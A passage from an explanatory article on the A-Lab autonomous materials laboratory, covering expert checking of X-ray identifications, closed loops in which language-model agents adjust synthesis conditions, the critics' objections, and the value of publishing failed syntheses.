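The A-Lab also handles the recipe and the furnace work. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in 2026 that the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample, so a graduate student may get an alert at night and try to fix the problem remotely.

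The checking has changed since 2023, when the published count included the software's own identifications, which other chemists then challenged. For the set of 1,035 reactions between pairs of precursors, Walters and colleagues had two experts independently score every X-ray fit, with a third to settle disagreements. The 1,351 scans required at least 2,702 human judgments. Where the software had chosen the wrong compounds, a person refitted the pattern. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, a November 2026 study from the same laboratory, also left the final identification to experts.

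The software now also lets cell dimensions vary by only 1 percent, compared with 10 percent in the 2023 campaign. This makes it much harder to mistake one compound for another, but it works partly because the program looks for crystals that other people have already measured. The calculated cell of a predicted crystal may be further off, so a tight limit could reject the right answer. Expert time is therefore the main resource this arrangement uses once the robots are running, and new compounds will need more of it than known ones.

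### Loops that learn from failures

In a closed loop, each result changes what the laboratory tries next. In the glovebox version of the A-Lab, for example, an early lithium manganese scandium chloride conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre, and its X-ray pattern showed traces of unreacted material. A language-model agent concluded that 450 °C was too low and raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C. A slightly different composition then reached 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre, the best of the representative results that Fei and colleagues report.

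Another result shows why the choice of measurements matters. A chloride of lithium and four other metals conducted almost as well, but 15 to 30 percent of the sample was a second compound of a kind known to conduct lithium quickly. The agents repeatedly failed to remove this impurity without losing the conductivity, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the impurity was probably responsible for it. If the agents had measured only conductivity, they would probably have attributed it to the wrong crystal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a laboratory cannot detect a failure that none of its instruments measures. For instance, the glovebox laboratory's agents often explained results by the ordering of the metals, but the laboratory had no way to test this.

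The checks in this arrangement are therefore the X-ray and conductivity measurements and any later human review. The campaign covered 352 samples in 53 days, fewer than seven a day, and the agents chose 263 of them. People still sealed the X-ray samples by hand.

These loops change the next recipe or composition, but they do not retrain the model that proposes crystals. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) argues that test results should be used to retrain that model, and notes that robots would first need to handle more kinds of synthesis and measurement.

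Retraining also requires care in labeling failures. In the A-Lab's 2023 campaign, 70 percent of recipes failed, although most targets eventually formed. A generator that treated each failed recipe as proof of an impossible crystal would learn to avoid compounds that chemists can make. It would be safer to train the model that chooses recipes on these failures, and to label a crystal a failure only after several different routes have not produced it.

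### Autonomous laboratories in late 2026

The A-Lab has been running for about three years. Its 2026 papers on precursor pairs, reaction temperatures and lithium chlorides map reactions and improve known families of materials, and none repeats the 2023 claim to have made dozens of new compounds in a few weeks. According to Scientific American, a furnace system now being installed will follow reactions as they happen. Until now, researchers have mostly seen only the powder before and after heating. Other groups are building similar laboratories. The University of Nottingham announced one in November 2026 (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*).

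Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that, beyond the list of compounds, he wants to know whether one can "build an AI that acts like a scientist". He also argues that quick answers change the questions people ask, because somebody who waits three months for a result loses interest. Kristin Persson, who leads the Materials Project, wrote the precursor study with Ceder and others. They see making predicted compounds as the persistent bottleneck, and standardized robotic experiments as a way to collect the data that would ease it.

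The critics mostly object to the claims people make from these experiments. Palgrave and Schoop want researchers to rule out known compounds first, and Cheetham also wants evidence of a use before anyone calls a compound a material.

The two sides agree on more than they did in 2023. The A-Lab's researchers have accepted that experts must confirm what the software identifies, which was the critics' main practical demand. The two sides still disagree about whether making a disordered material confirms the prediction of an ordered one. Making materials faster also does not answer Cheetham's objection if those materials have no likely use.

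### The case for publishing failed syntheses

The shortlist formula shows why records of failed syntheses matter. Researchers can estimate how many real compounds a filter keeps by running it on known compounds, as Pires and colleagues did with the hull. Estimating how many impossible compounds it passes requires records of failed attempts, which chemists seldom publish. Without them, a filter that passes 1 percent of impossible compounds can't be distinguished from one that passes 20 percent, although the first would give a mostly usable shortlist and the second a nearly useless one.

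Small studies alone can't provide enough data. Only 11 compounds met the three criteria that Di Gianluca and colleagues propose. Eight of them formed, but with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 94 percent. The researchers call for tests on many more targets, especially compositions that nobody has examined, and for reports of failures as well as successes.

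The main objection to recording failures is that they are hard to interpret. Two of the A-Lab's failed targets formed after regrinding and more heating, so a bare list of "unmakeable" compounds would mislead. A useful record has to include the conditions. Walters and colleagues publish the measured temperature profile, the mass of each powder, the raw X-ray scan and the experts' score for their reactions. They advise against including poorly fitted patterns in an analysis without saying so.

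Robots can record failed syntheses with almost no extra work, because they log every run whether or not it succeeds. A chemist has to write up a failed attempt by hand, with little prospect of publishing it. Chemists will probably keep most of their failures in notebooks until journals or databases accept short reports of them.
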